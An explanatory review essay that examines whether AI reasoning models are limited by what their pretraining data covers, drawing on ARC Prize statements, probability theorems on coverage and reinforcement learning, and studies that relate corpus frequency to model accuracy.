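# Whether AI Reasoning Is Bounded by Pretraining Knowledge, and How It Compares with Human Reasoning

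## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of writing to predict what comes next in a text. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained such models further to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers call these reasoning models, and they do far better than earlier language models at mathematics, programming and puzzles.

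Researchers disagree about whether a model can reason well about subjects its training text didn't cover. Some think it can't, and that its intermediate steps recombine solutions people had already written down. Others think a model trained on enough examples of reasoning acquires a general skill that it can apply to new subjects. If the first view is right, automating a new field requires first collecting data about that field, and problems far from anything in the data stay out of reach. Researchers usually compare models with humans, who supposedly manage with much less data.

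### The wording of the claim

The sceptical view is stated concisely by the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet introduced in 2019 and that are meant to need almost no prior knowledge. In the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI systems can reliably automate a domain of tasks when two conditions hold. First, "sufficient task knowledge coverage exists in the pretraining corpus", the text from which a model first learns. Second, the task "provides a verifiable feedback signal", a dependable way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a test that a computer program must pass. They contrasted this with human reasoning, which "is not similarly bound to knowledge", and listed methods to separate knowledge from reasoning among the new ideas that the field still needs.

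Chollet and colleagues credit reasoning systems with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to deal with new problems rather than reuse learned answers. They say such systems can adapt to tasks "somewhat removed from their precise knowledge base", provided the underlying model has a grounding in the broader domain. The claim is therefore about how far a task can be from what a system already knows, but they do not quantify "somewhat".

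The foundation published the claim three times within about four months, and the wording changed. In its competition results of December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) located the coverage "in the foundational model"; a month later, the foundation located it in the pretraining corpus. Coverage in the two can differ, because a model may retain nothing usable from a fact that occurs once in the corpus, and may learn in later training what the corpus lacked. The claim about people also changed, from saying that human reasoning "is not bound to knowledge" to the milder "not similarly bound". One example of a person reasoning badly for lack of knowledge would count against the first version, but judging the milder one requires comparing how much knowledge limits people and AI.

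The strongest wording is in the foundation's March 2026 paper on its next benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3*, where it wrote that models "remain bound to task-specific training, albeit now over task-specific reasoning chains". In other words, a model no longer needs to have seen the task in training, but it still needs to have seen the kind of reasoning that solves it.

Chollet and colleagues argue that automation works where two conditions both hold, but this does not show that it fails where one of them is missing. Their supporting evidence is a list of successes from 2025: progress on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in the ICPC programming contest. These domains all have plenty of written material and checkable answers, so the successes are equally consistent with the claim and with its denial. Establishing a limit requires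 evidence from domains where coverage is thin.

New discoveries alone do not settle whether AI reasoning is bounded by pretraining knowledge. Chollet and colleagues expect AI to produce new scientific knowledge "in fields with adequate knowledge coverage", and they cite a quantum physics result that the physicist Steve Hsu obtained using a system that pairs an idea generator with a verifier. They place a machine that adapts efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation in "the realm of science fiction". A critic who cites a new theorem therefore has to show that the AI lacked adequate knowledge coverage for it.

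### Intelligence as efficiency

The claim is based on a definition from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which describes a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. In outline, the formula divides the difficulty of generalisation by the sum of the system's priors (what it has before it starts learning) and its experience, then averages the result over tasks. If two systems begin with equal priors and reach the same standard at a game, one after a hundred rounds and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

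Chollet avoids measuring skill directly because a developer can produce high performance on almost any fixed task by supplying enough hand-written rules or training data. The performance then reflects what the developer supplied. In an analogy of his that The Decoder reported, skill is like travelling on an existing road network, and intelligence is like building roads to new places. The foundation therefore treats coverage, which the developer supplies, as a defect even when the covered model performs superbly.

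The definition conflicts slightly with the remark about people. Its formula includes priors and experience for humans as well as machines, and Chollet argued in the same paper that human cognition is specialised and rests on priors. By his account, human reasoning cannot be free of prior knowledge. The defensible claim is that people need less experience than machines to learn each new skill.

Even that version depends on which experience one counts. *ARC-AGI-3* measures efficiency by the number of moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's model used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The foundation called this progress towards generalisation, though not general intelligence. The count starts when the game does, so it excludes both the model's training and the human player's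 childhood. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, the foundation has since chosen what it calls the "invention gap" as the target of its next test, meaning the creation of new ideas as opposed to the application of known ones.

### How a reasoning model is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from those before it. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model can take any opening text and assign a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Software generates an answer by sampling, which means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities,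 appending it to the text, and repeating. The same question can therefore get different answers.

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer. When adding long numbers, for example, a model can write down each column and carry instead of producing the total at once. It can then use these earlier results in later steps, because everything it has written becomes part of the input for the next token. Researchers found in 2022 that prompting a model to work this way improved its answers.

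Companies then began to train for it, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples several attempts at a problem. A verifier, such as a program that compares the final number with the known answer, accepts or rejects each one. The training algorithm makes the tokens of accepted attempts more probable and those of rejected attempts less so, and the cycle repeats over many thousands of problems. In its plain form, the procedure uses only attempts that the model itself has sampled, so it has no success to reinforce if every attempt at a problem fails.

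Developers can reduce that limitation by choosing the problems. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model generates up to millions of new tasks of a given kind, solves them, checks the solutions with a verifier and trains on the reasoning behind those that pass. Coverage of a domain may thus come from later training, so a statement about the pretraining corpus alone will not account for it.

To find out what RLVR has added, researchers often compare a model before and after it with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a given problem on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

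$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose p is 1%. One try will nearly always fail, but a hundred tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If RLVR then raises p to 60%, the success rate on a single try increases sixtyfold, while the success rate over a hundred tries rises from 63% to practically 100%. One might say that the base model could already find the solution and that RLVR only made it do so reliably. If p had started at one in a billion, nobody sampling the base model would have found the solution, and the same final 60% would look like a new ability. Success over many tries is a weaker measure of reasoning when answers are short, because some tries will reach the correct answer by a lucky guess.

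### What "coverage" can mean

Addition in base 9 is a convenient test case. The digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. In 57 + 68, the right-hand column adds up to fifteen, which is one nine and six left over, so it gives 6 and carries 1. The next column holds 5, 6 and the carried 1, which make twelve, or one nine and three left over. The answer is 136, whereas in base 10 it would be 125.

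Coverage of *facts* means that the training data contains the information a task needs. The task here needs only the available digits and the rule that each column is worth nine times the one to its right. Any large corpus includes this information somewhere.

Coverage of *procedures* means that the data shows how to do such a task. Many school texts show column addition with carrying, nearly always with a carry at ten. Whether this covers base 9 depends on how one describes the procedure, because the data has many examples of "carry when the column reaches the base" but few of "carry at nine". The corpus gives no basis for choosing between the two descriptions, and much of the disagreement about whether models generalise is about which one to use.

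Coverage in *probability* is how likely the trained model is to produce a correct solution when sampled. A model could state the rules of base 9 perfectly and still put most of its probability on 125, because that is what usually follows "57 + 68". Coverage also tends to fall as solutions get longer. A model that gets each column right nine times in ten, independently, will complete a twenty-column sum correctly about 12% of the time. If it gets each column right only half the time, the figure drops to about one in a million, even though every column uses the same procedure. Theorists make this precise with the coverage profile, which compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference distribution.

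Whichever meaning researchers adopt, they must measure coverage independently of the success it is meant to explain. If they infer that the data covered a task because the model solved it, no result could refute the claim. They can search a corpus for facts and worked solutions, and estimate probabilities by sampling a model before the training under study. Outsiders can do neither for most commercial models, so much of the useful evidence comes from open models or from small ones that researchers train themselves.

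### How tight is the bound?

"Bounded by knowledge" can also mean more than one thing. On the mildest reading, the *graded* one, accuracy rises with coverage, so a model should do worse in base 9 than in base 10 on sums of the same length. Accuracy that stayed constant across wide differences in coverage, with difficulty held fixed, would count against this reading. It is the easiest reading to support and the least damaging to AI, since most people would presumably also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9. Confirming it in models would not establish a contrast with humans unless someone measured how steeply performance declines in both.

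A stronger reading is about *elicitation*, the claim that later training only brings out what pretraining supplied. On this reading, RLVR could turn a model that occasionally adds correctly in base 9 into one that nearly always does, but could not create the ability. A problem would count against this reading if the base model failed it in as many samples as it is practical to draw, and the same model solved it after RLVR without having received worked solutions from elsewhere. Suppose a base model never completes a twenty-column sum in base 9, then trains with a verifier on two-column sums and afterwards solves the twenty-column ones. Training has produced something new in terms of probability, but a defender can reply that the procedure of carrying was in the corpus from the start and the model has only learned to repeat it without error. Both descriptions are accurate, so a dispute over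 elicitation cannot be settled without fixing the meaning of coverage.

On the *strict* reading, a model can solve nothing outside its coverage. A single verified counterexample would refute this, but what counts as one depends on what coverage means. If coverage means facts, the claim is close to trivial, since no human or machine can use information they don't have and can't look up or derive. If it means probability, there is no exact boundary, because a standard language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so one has to set a cut-off, such as a million samples. The claim is most substantial when coverage means procedures. A telling case would be a model whose training data contained no arithmetic outside base 10, but which added correctly in base 9 once a prompt had explained the rule. A defender could still argue that carrying at nine closely resembles carrying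 at ten, so procedures with no close equivalent in the data are a better test.

Chollet and colleagues' texts best fit the view that training of some kind sets the limit, that a model can reach a modest distance past it, and that moving the limit further takes new data and new verifiers, where a person would need only a little experience. This view does not fit neatly into any of the readings above. "Fundamentally constrained" is stronger than the graded reading, but they allow for tasks somewhat removed from what a model knows, which rules out the strict reading, at least for exact procedures. They also do not defend the elicitation reading as such, since *ARC-AGI-3* credits later training with supplying reasoning chains that a model can then use.

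## What probability theory says about the limit

When coverage means probability, whether a model seems able to solve a problem depends on how many times it is sampled. Suppose a base model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each independent try (a pass@1 of 0.01%). The chance of at least one success is about 1.3% in 128 tries and about 63% in 10,000. A researcher who samples the model 128 times will almost always conclude that it can't solve the problem, while one who samples it 10,000 times will probably conclude that it can.

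The same arithmetic limits RLVR, because developers commonly have the model make only a small group of attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, about 0.16% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success, and the rest contain nothing to reinforce. If the chance per attempt were 1%, about 15% of groups would contain a success, and training could start to build on those successes.

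A long run of failures does not prove that the probability of success is zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 8,192 failures in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the probability is below about 1 in 2,700.

### The coverage profile

To describe a model's coverage over many prompts and many possible responses, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, defined the coverage profile:

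$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(P\,\|\,Q)=\Pr\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

Here x is a random prompt, and y is a complete response sampled from P, a reference distribution such as the source of the training data or an ideal solver of some task. Q is the trained model, and N is a threshold that corresponds to a sampling budget. The profile is the share of the reference's responses that are at least N times less probable under Q than under P. Despite its name, the profile measures what the model fails to cover, so lower is better.

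If the reference always gives one particular solution and the model gives it with probability 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 10,000. The solution counts as uncovered at N = 1,000 and as covered at N = 20,000.

Chen and colleagues use the profile to analyse best-of-N sampling, in which software draws N responses from a model and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. If the verifier only accepts or rejects responses, the success rate is pass@N. They prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N sampling to work. Suppose that 5% of an ideal solver's responses are ones that the model is at least 1,000 times less likely to give than the solver is. The best of 9,300 samples from the model will then succeed at most six percentage points less often than the ideal solver.

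They also prove that good coverage is necessary in the worst case. For any model and reference, there is a task on which best-of-N falls short of the reference by at least half the value of the profile at 2N. To prove this, they construct a verifier that accepts only responses at least 2N times more probable under the reference than under the model. The chance that N samples from the model include an accepted response is then at most half the chance that a single sample from the reference is accepted.

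Few real verifiers accept only a response that the model almost never produces. A model that rarely produces one proof of a theorem may often produce another, and most verifiers would accept either. Chen and colleagues point out that when only the final answer matters, coverage of answers is enough, whatever chain of thought leads to them. Their proof that coverage is necessary applies only to best-of-N, and they write that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning remain unclear.

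### Coverage and the training loss

Developers do not train a model to improve its coverage profile directly. In pretraining they minimise cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives high probability to the text that actually came next. Some cross-entropy is unavoidable, because text is partly unpredictable. The avoidable part is the KL divergence, the average over the data distribution's responses of the logarithm of the ratio in the coverage profile. The KL divergence is thus the mean of this logarithm, and the profile is the share of cases in which it reaches log N. A quantity with a small mean can't be large very often, apart from a correction for negative values, which leads to the bound

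$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(P_D\,\|\,Q)\;\le\;\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_D\,\|\,Q)}{\log N-1}\qquad(N>e),$$

where P_D is the distribution that produced the training data and the logarithms are natural.

This bound is of little use for long answers. With a KL divergence of 2 and N = 10,000, it guarantees that at most 24% of responses are uncovered. But the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of contributions from all its tokens, so it generally grows with length. If an answer ten times as long has a divergence of 20, the bound at N = 10,000 is 244%, which guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 24% would take about 10³⁶ samples.

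The bound is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions, so nobody can improve it much in general. It is loose for many trained models because a few extremely improbable responses can dominate the KL divergence, which is a mean. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a yes-or-no event. Suppose the event happens once in a million cases and never occurs in 1,000 training examples. The model that fits those examples best gives the event probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but the coverage profile is only one in a million because everything else is covered.

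Their main theorem extends this to next-token prediction in general. In simple families of models, the uncovered share falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples and depends only logarithmically on answer length, whereas the KL divergence can grow in direct proportion to length. This is because a candidate model is penalized by at least log N for each training example it makes N times too improbable, so a candidate with many such examples can't be the one that fits the data best. When Chen and colleagues trained small models to find paths through graphs, the KL divergence grew with path length but the uncovered share did not. In another experiment, though, the uncovered share rose late in training while the KL divergence kept falling.

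The theorem assumes that some model in the family matches the data distribution exactly. It applies to the best-fitting model, which training may not find. Chen and colleagues show that with plain stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, coverage can get worse as length increases, and that rescaling the updates can prevent this.

The example of the rare event also shows that a good profile guarantees little about obscure subjects. The profile is low there because the event hardly ever happens, even though the model handles it as badly as possible. Similarly, a model could cover nearly all of its data distribution and still give extremely low probabilities to correct solutions in a field that makes up a millionth of it. Chollet and colleagues' claim is about such thinly covered fields.

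### The premise about the data

Chen and colleagues assume that good responses to the task have at least some minimum probability under the data distribution. Without this assumption, they write, there is "little hope" that next-token prediction will produce good coverage.

The strength of their guarantee depends on that minimum. If a response from the data distribution is correct 10% of the time, the uncovered share can lower the success rate by up to ten times its size, so 1% uncovered lowers it by at most ten percentage points. If a response is correct only once in 10,000 times, the multiplier is 10,000, and with 1% uncovered there is no guarantee. The theorems describe how a model inherits coverage from its data, so they are of little use where the data has almost none.

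The data distribution in this premise is the idealised source from which the corpus is a finite sample, and it gives probability to texts that nobody has written yet. For example, two particular twenty-digit numbers in base 9 have almost certainly never been added in print. But if people who write out such sums usually get them right, the data distribution gives the correct answer a high probability. A model can therefore satisfy the premise on problems whose solutions are nowhere in its training text.

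### Zero and nearly zero

Wu and colleagues tried to derive a strict limit on RLVR. Plain RLVR reinforces only responses the model samples, so it can never raise a response's probability from zero. The set of correct responses with probability above zero, which they call the support, can therefore shrink during training but never grow. So as the number of tries approaches infinity, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's.

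Exact zeros are rare, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of this argument. Language models compute probabilities with softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers. If every response has a positive probability, the theorem excludes nothing, and pass@k approaches 100% for both models on any problem that has a correct response. Exact zeros appear when sampling software discards the least likely tokens, as Wu and colleagues' software did, but anyone can change that setting.

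Wu and colleagues therefore also proved a version that replaces zero with a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. It limits how probable a response that starts below the threshold can become, given the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model. This limit is very loose. Even with its other terms at their most restrictive, a divergence of 0.01 allows such a response to reach a probability of about 14%, and at 0.5 the limit passes 100%. Some developers also train without any penalty on divergence.

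In a later version of the paper, Wu and colleagues analysed an idealised update that multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. This update adds no new solutions, since the correct responses keep their relative probabilities. But if it weights correct responses 10,000 times as heavily as wrong ones, it raises a 1 in 10,000 chance of success to about 50%. Reweighting can therefore make a solution common that the model almost never produced before, provided that training finds it. Measured pass@k curves provide evidence of how often this happens in practice.

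Another gap in the support argument is that it treats each response separately, although a network computes all its probabilities from the same parameters. Training on two-column sums in base 9 can therefore make correct answers more likely on twenty-column sums that the model never sampled in training.

Poor coverage is better understood as increasing the sampling that training needs than as putting solutions out of reach. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count verifier calls separately from sampled responses. An algorithm that seeks out informative responses can get by with few verifier calls, even if the base model's coverage is poor. But they prove that any algorithm that works by sampling from the model must draw a number of samples at least proportional to the coverage coefficient, up to a cap that depends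 on how strongly training penalises departures from the base model. This coefficient is the largest factor by which the ideal trained model makes any response more probable than the base model does. If the base model produces a solution once in 10,000 samples and the ideal trained model produces it almost every time, the coefficient is about 10,000.

Reinforcement learning can need an astronomical number of verifier calls. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies simplified language models in which training adjusts only the last layer. If the base model gives the correct response probability α, the number of calls needed grows in proportion to 1/α. Where the base model does no better than random guessing, 1/α grows exponentially with the length of the response. For example, a random guess at a twenty-digit answer in base 9 is right about once in 10¹⁹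 tries. These simplified models share parameters across problems, so the result partly answers the point about practice on short problems. But it describes the worst case, and sharing may help a great deal on tasks with more structure.

### Checking partial work

All these amounts of computation apply when the verifier judges only complete responses. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently. The model then needs an average of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full attempts, or 10,240 steps, to produce a correct solution. If a checker instead examines each step as the model writes it, and the model can retry a wrong step before going on, the same probabilities give an average of two tries per step, or about 20 for the whole solution.

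*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the general form of this example. If each of D steps has even odds of being right, generating complete attempts until one is correct takes 2^D × D steps on average, while checking each step before continuing takes 2D. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu found a similar gain in training, where the number of verifier calls grows only linearly with length if the verifier rewards each correct token. For the twenty-digit sum, guessing one digit at a time takes about 180 guesses. This kind of learning depends on whether the model gives each correct next token a reasonable probability, which is a much weaker requirement than giving the whole correct response a reasonable probability.

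The hard part is obtaining the checker. Botta and colleagues assume a perfect one, which accepts a partial answer exactly when some continuation would make it correct. This is easy for column addition, where each digit is either right or wrong, but much harder for a mathematical proof. Proof-checking software can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not lead to a proof, and most of the work of finding a proof is identifying the steps that do.

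Botta and colleagues also discuss the knapsack problem, which is to select numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Anyone can check a finished selection by adding it up, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. A perfect checker of partial selections would make it easy to build a solution one number at a time, so checking partial selections must be as hard as solving the problem. In such cases, step-by-step checking only moves the difficulty from the model to the checker.

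An imperfect checker can still save a lot of work. If the checker in the ten-step example accepts every correct step and one in ten wrong steps, about 39% of the solutions that pass every check will be right throughout. If a final verifier rejects the others and the model starts again each time, a correct solution takes about 47 step attempts on average, far fewer than 10,240. These figures assume that the checker is equally accurate everywhere. Botta and colleagues expect a real checker's accuracy to depend on how far a partial answer is from its training data, so if the checker is a trained model, what that data covers matters too.

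### Where the probability comes from

These theorems limit how efficiently a developer can find and reinforce a response, given its probability under the base model, regardless of why it has that probability. If two models each solve a problem once in 100 tries, one because it has partly memorised a published solution and the other because it applies a general method unreliably, both need the same number of samples on average to reach a first success. Foster and colleagues describe coverage as "a form of hidden knowledge", but in their mathematics it is a ratio of probabilities, which could result from stored text, generalisation or both.

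Probability theory supports a modified form of the two conditions that Chollet and colleagues set for reliable automation. If feedback comes only as a verdict on complete responses, reinforcement learning needs a verifier and a non-negligible starting probability of a correct response. This does not imply that the probability has to come from task knowledge in the corpus.

The same arithmetic applies to people. A person who guesses at ten even-odds steps, and learns only whether the whole sequence was right, also needs 1,024 attempts on average. If people do better on unfamiliar problems, they may start with better guesses or be better at noticing when a partial solution has gone wrong. Both explanations are consistent with the theorems, and neither advantage would show that human reasoning is free of prior knowledge.

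Repeated sampling can measure how often a model solves a problem, but not where the ability came from. The coverage profile does not help either, because computing it requires the true probabilities of the data distribution, which are generally unknown. To distinguish stored solutions from generalisation, researchers have to compare the training data with what the model gets right.

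## Corpus statistics compared with model accuracy

The simplest way to compare corpus statistics with model accuracy is to count how often things occur in the training text and check whether a model is more accurate on those that occur more often.

### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. They had it multiply and add pairs of small numbers, and counted how often the first number of each pair occurs in the Pile. Their measure is the performance gap:

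$$\Delta=\mathrm{Acc}(\Omega_{>90\%})-\mathrm{Acc}(\Omega_{<10\%}).$$

The first term is the model's average accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers, and the second is its average accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B answered 35.9% of the multiplication problems correctly. The gap in accuracy between the most common and the rarest numbers was 77.6 percentage points, so the model must have scored at least 77.6% on the most common and at most 22.4% on the rarest. On addition problems, it scored 88.2%, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, the model's pretraining data.

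Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well with 23 and 24, but the accuracy of the model they tested differed by more than 20 points between the two. The multiplication gap grew to 89.9 points when they ranked problems by how often the first number occurs within five words of the correct answer. One would expect this if the model had partly memorised multiplication tables.

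But frequent numbers may also be easier. The most common numbers in ordinary text tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87 regardless of what one has read. Difficulty explains the difference between 23 and 24 less well, but Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say that they may have missed other confounders. The gap also depends on the model's overall accuracy. GPT-J-6B reached 100% with sixteen examples when converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, and this left no room for a gap. A stronger model could therefore show a smaller gap without using a different method.

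### Facts and the documents that contain them

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) compares models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000.

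They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) twice, once on a full corpus and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on questions that had lost few, which both models mostly got wrong. This is good evidence that coverage of facts in the training data causes factual accuracy, as most people would have expected.

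Kandpal and colleagues also checked whether questions about rare facts are harder for people. People did best on the questions with the fewest related documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. But these people could read the relevant background text, so the check shows that the rare questions were not harder to understand, not that the facts were equally easy to learn.

Their counts were rough, since only a third of the 300 "relevant" documents they inspected contained enough information to answer the question. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) produced better counts by labelling mentions of people, places and other entities throughout the English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team". They trained models of up to a billion parameters on this corpus, so anyone can look up which passages mention a fact and at which training step each one appeared.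 The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the subject's popularity on Wikipedia, a common substitute for such counts.

Frequency still left much unexplained. During training, the largest model learned 8% of the facts that appeared in one to ten passages and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than a thousand. Gottesman and colleagues also found that, among frequent facts, the model was more accurate on those whose passages named both entities explicitly. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Pythia-12B, another open model, rose with how often the training data mentioned an entity and with how often it used the particular name in the question.

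### Correct answers from a shortcut

A model can also use frequency to answer correctly without knowledge. Asked which of two countries is larger, it can pick the one mentioned more often in its training data. This rule beats chance because larger countries generally get more mentions (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales). It gives the wrong answer for France and Brazil, since France has 211.5 million mentions in the corpus of OLMo-2, an open family of models, and Brazil has 67.3 million.

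*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined OLMo-2 models at many points in training to see which rule best predicted their choices. At the earliest available point for the largest model (32 billion parameters), frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 kinds of comparison. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent one is usually wrong. When comparing countries by area, all four models later favoured whichever country came in a particular position in the question. Only the two largest went on to compare the actual areas, the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion.

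The two smaller models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, never learned the comparison, although models in the family share most of their pretraining data. What a model can do therefore depends on more than what its corpus covers. Chan and colleagues also trained their own small models. Making all countries about equally frequent in the training data weakened the shortcut and sped up learning, so the data at least partly caused the shortcut. When trained on ordinary data, these models still did better late in training if the correct country was also the more frequent one.

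Word frequencies alone can predict some benchmark scores. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on four corpora and compared the word frequencies of each corpus with those of ten tests, mostly of science and common sense. On every test, models were more accurate when their corpus matched the test more closely. Nearly all the test words occurred in all four corpora, so their relative frequency mattered, rather than whether they appeared at all.

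In another experiment, Kim and colleagues selected training documents to match the vocabulary of seven tests. With one of the two corpora they filtered, this steadily raised the average score on those tests, but not on four others. Such tests typically take the option a model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so familiar wording can raise the score without any improvement in reasoning.

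### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Coverage of procedures is harder to count than coverage of facts, so *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared common and rare versions of the same task. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is no simpler than a shift of 2, but it is about 60 times as common online because internet forums often use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, decoded the shift of 13 much more accurately. It also translated 42% of sentences correctly into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare variant.

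McCoy and colleagues then kept the task the same and varied the answer. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The procedure was identical, so coverage of the procedure can't explain the difference. They explain it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

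Here the input is the coded message and the output is a candidate decoding. A perfect decoder would set the first factor on the right to zero for every wrong decoding, so the second factor would not matter. An imperfect decoder leaves wrong decodings some probability. Suppose a model makes the coded message a million times more probable under the correct, odd sentence than under a fluent wrong one, but the fluent sentence is a billion times more probable as English. The model then rates the wrong decoding a thousand times more probable than the correct one. GPT-4 made errors of this type. With a shift of 12, it decoded a message about something not being planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

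These results support the graded reading of the claim, that accuracy falls as coverage falls, but not a strict limit. McCoy and colleagues explicitly claim only that some tasks are harder for language models, not that models can't do them. Most of their tests asked for an answer without a chain of thought.

### Tracing reasoning back to documents

Counting requires researchers to decide in advance what to count. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead started from a model's answers and estimated which pretraining documents had made them more likely. The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changes. Doing that for millions of documents is impossible, so they used influence functions, which estimate the result from the trained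 model:

$$\mathcal{I}(x)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta).$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is its prediction error on document x, and f is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the answer. The last factor describes how training on the document pushes each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how the total training error curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, with the minus sign, turns that push into an estimate of how the parameters would shift if the document counted slightly more in training. The first factor converts this shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

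For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Ruis and colleagues had to approximate it. To check the approximation, they removed high-scoring documents from the data of a smaller fine-tuning run and retrained. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

The researchers scored 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the models wrote out their steps as they did two-step arithmetic, found the slope of a line through two points, or solved simple equations.

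| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 7.4% | 0% |

The influential documents for reasoning questions tended to show how to do the calculation. The top 100 documents included a formula or code for computing slopes for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. Stored answers would not produce this pattern, because the answer to one slope problem doesn't help solve another.

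The main weakness is that the 5 million documents are only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues reply that the sample did contain many answers, but that these had little influence. Their evidence is good for arithmetic, where they searched part of the sample and found worked steps for 13 of 20 questions in documents outside the 500 most influential. It is weaker for slopes and equations, where the search found only three such steps. The strongest evidence against retrieval for those problems is that the same documents helped with many different ones.

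Influence mostly did not carry over between kinds of reasoning, so a document that helped with slopes did not generally help with arithmetic. This fits the ARC Prize Foundation's later wording, which ties models to the kinds of reasoning in their training. But the models already scored at least 80% on these school exercises. The experiment shows how models handle procedures that the corpus covers well, but it did not test what they do when the corpus has no suitable procedure.

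### Knowledge that models have but do not use

If missing knowledge were the main limit on reasoning, models that know more about a question should answer it better. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *KnowledgeBerg* with 4,800 multiple-choice questions that each depend on a complete set of items, such as the 88 official constellations. They distinguished three kinds of failure. A model may lack some of the items (completeness), not recognise that the question depends on them (awareness), or make a mistake when sorting, counting or comparing them (application).

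Across eleven open models, a model's ability to list the items had almost no correlation (0.002) with whether it answered the question correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because listing is an imperfect test of knowledge. A model may leave out items it would recognise, and it can answer many questions without the full list.

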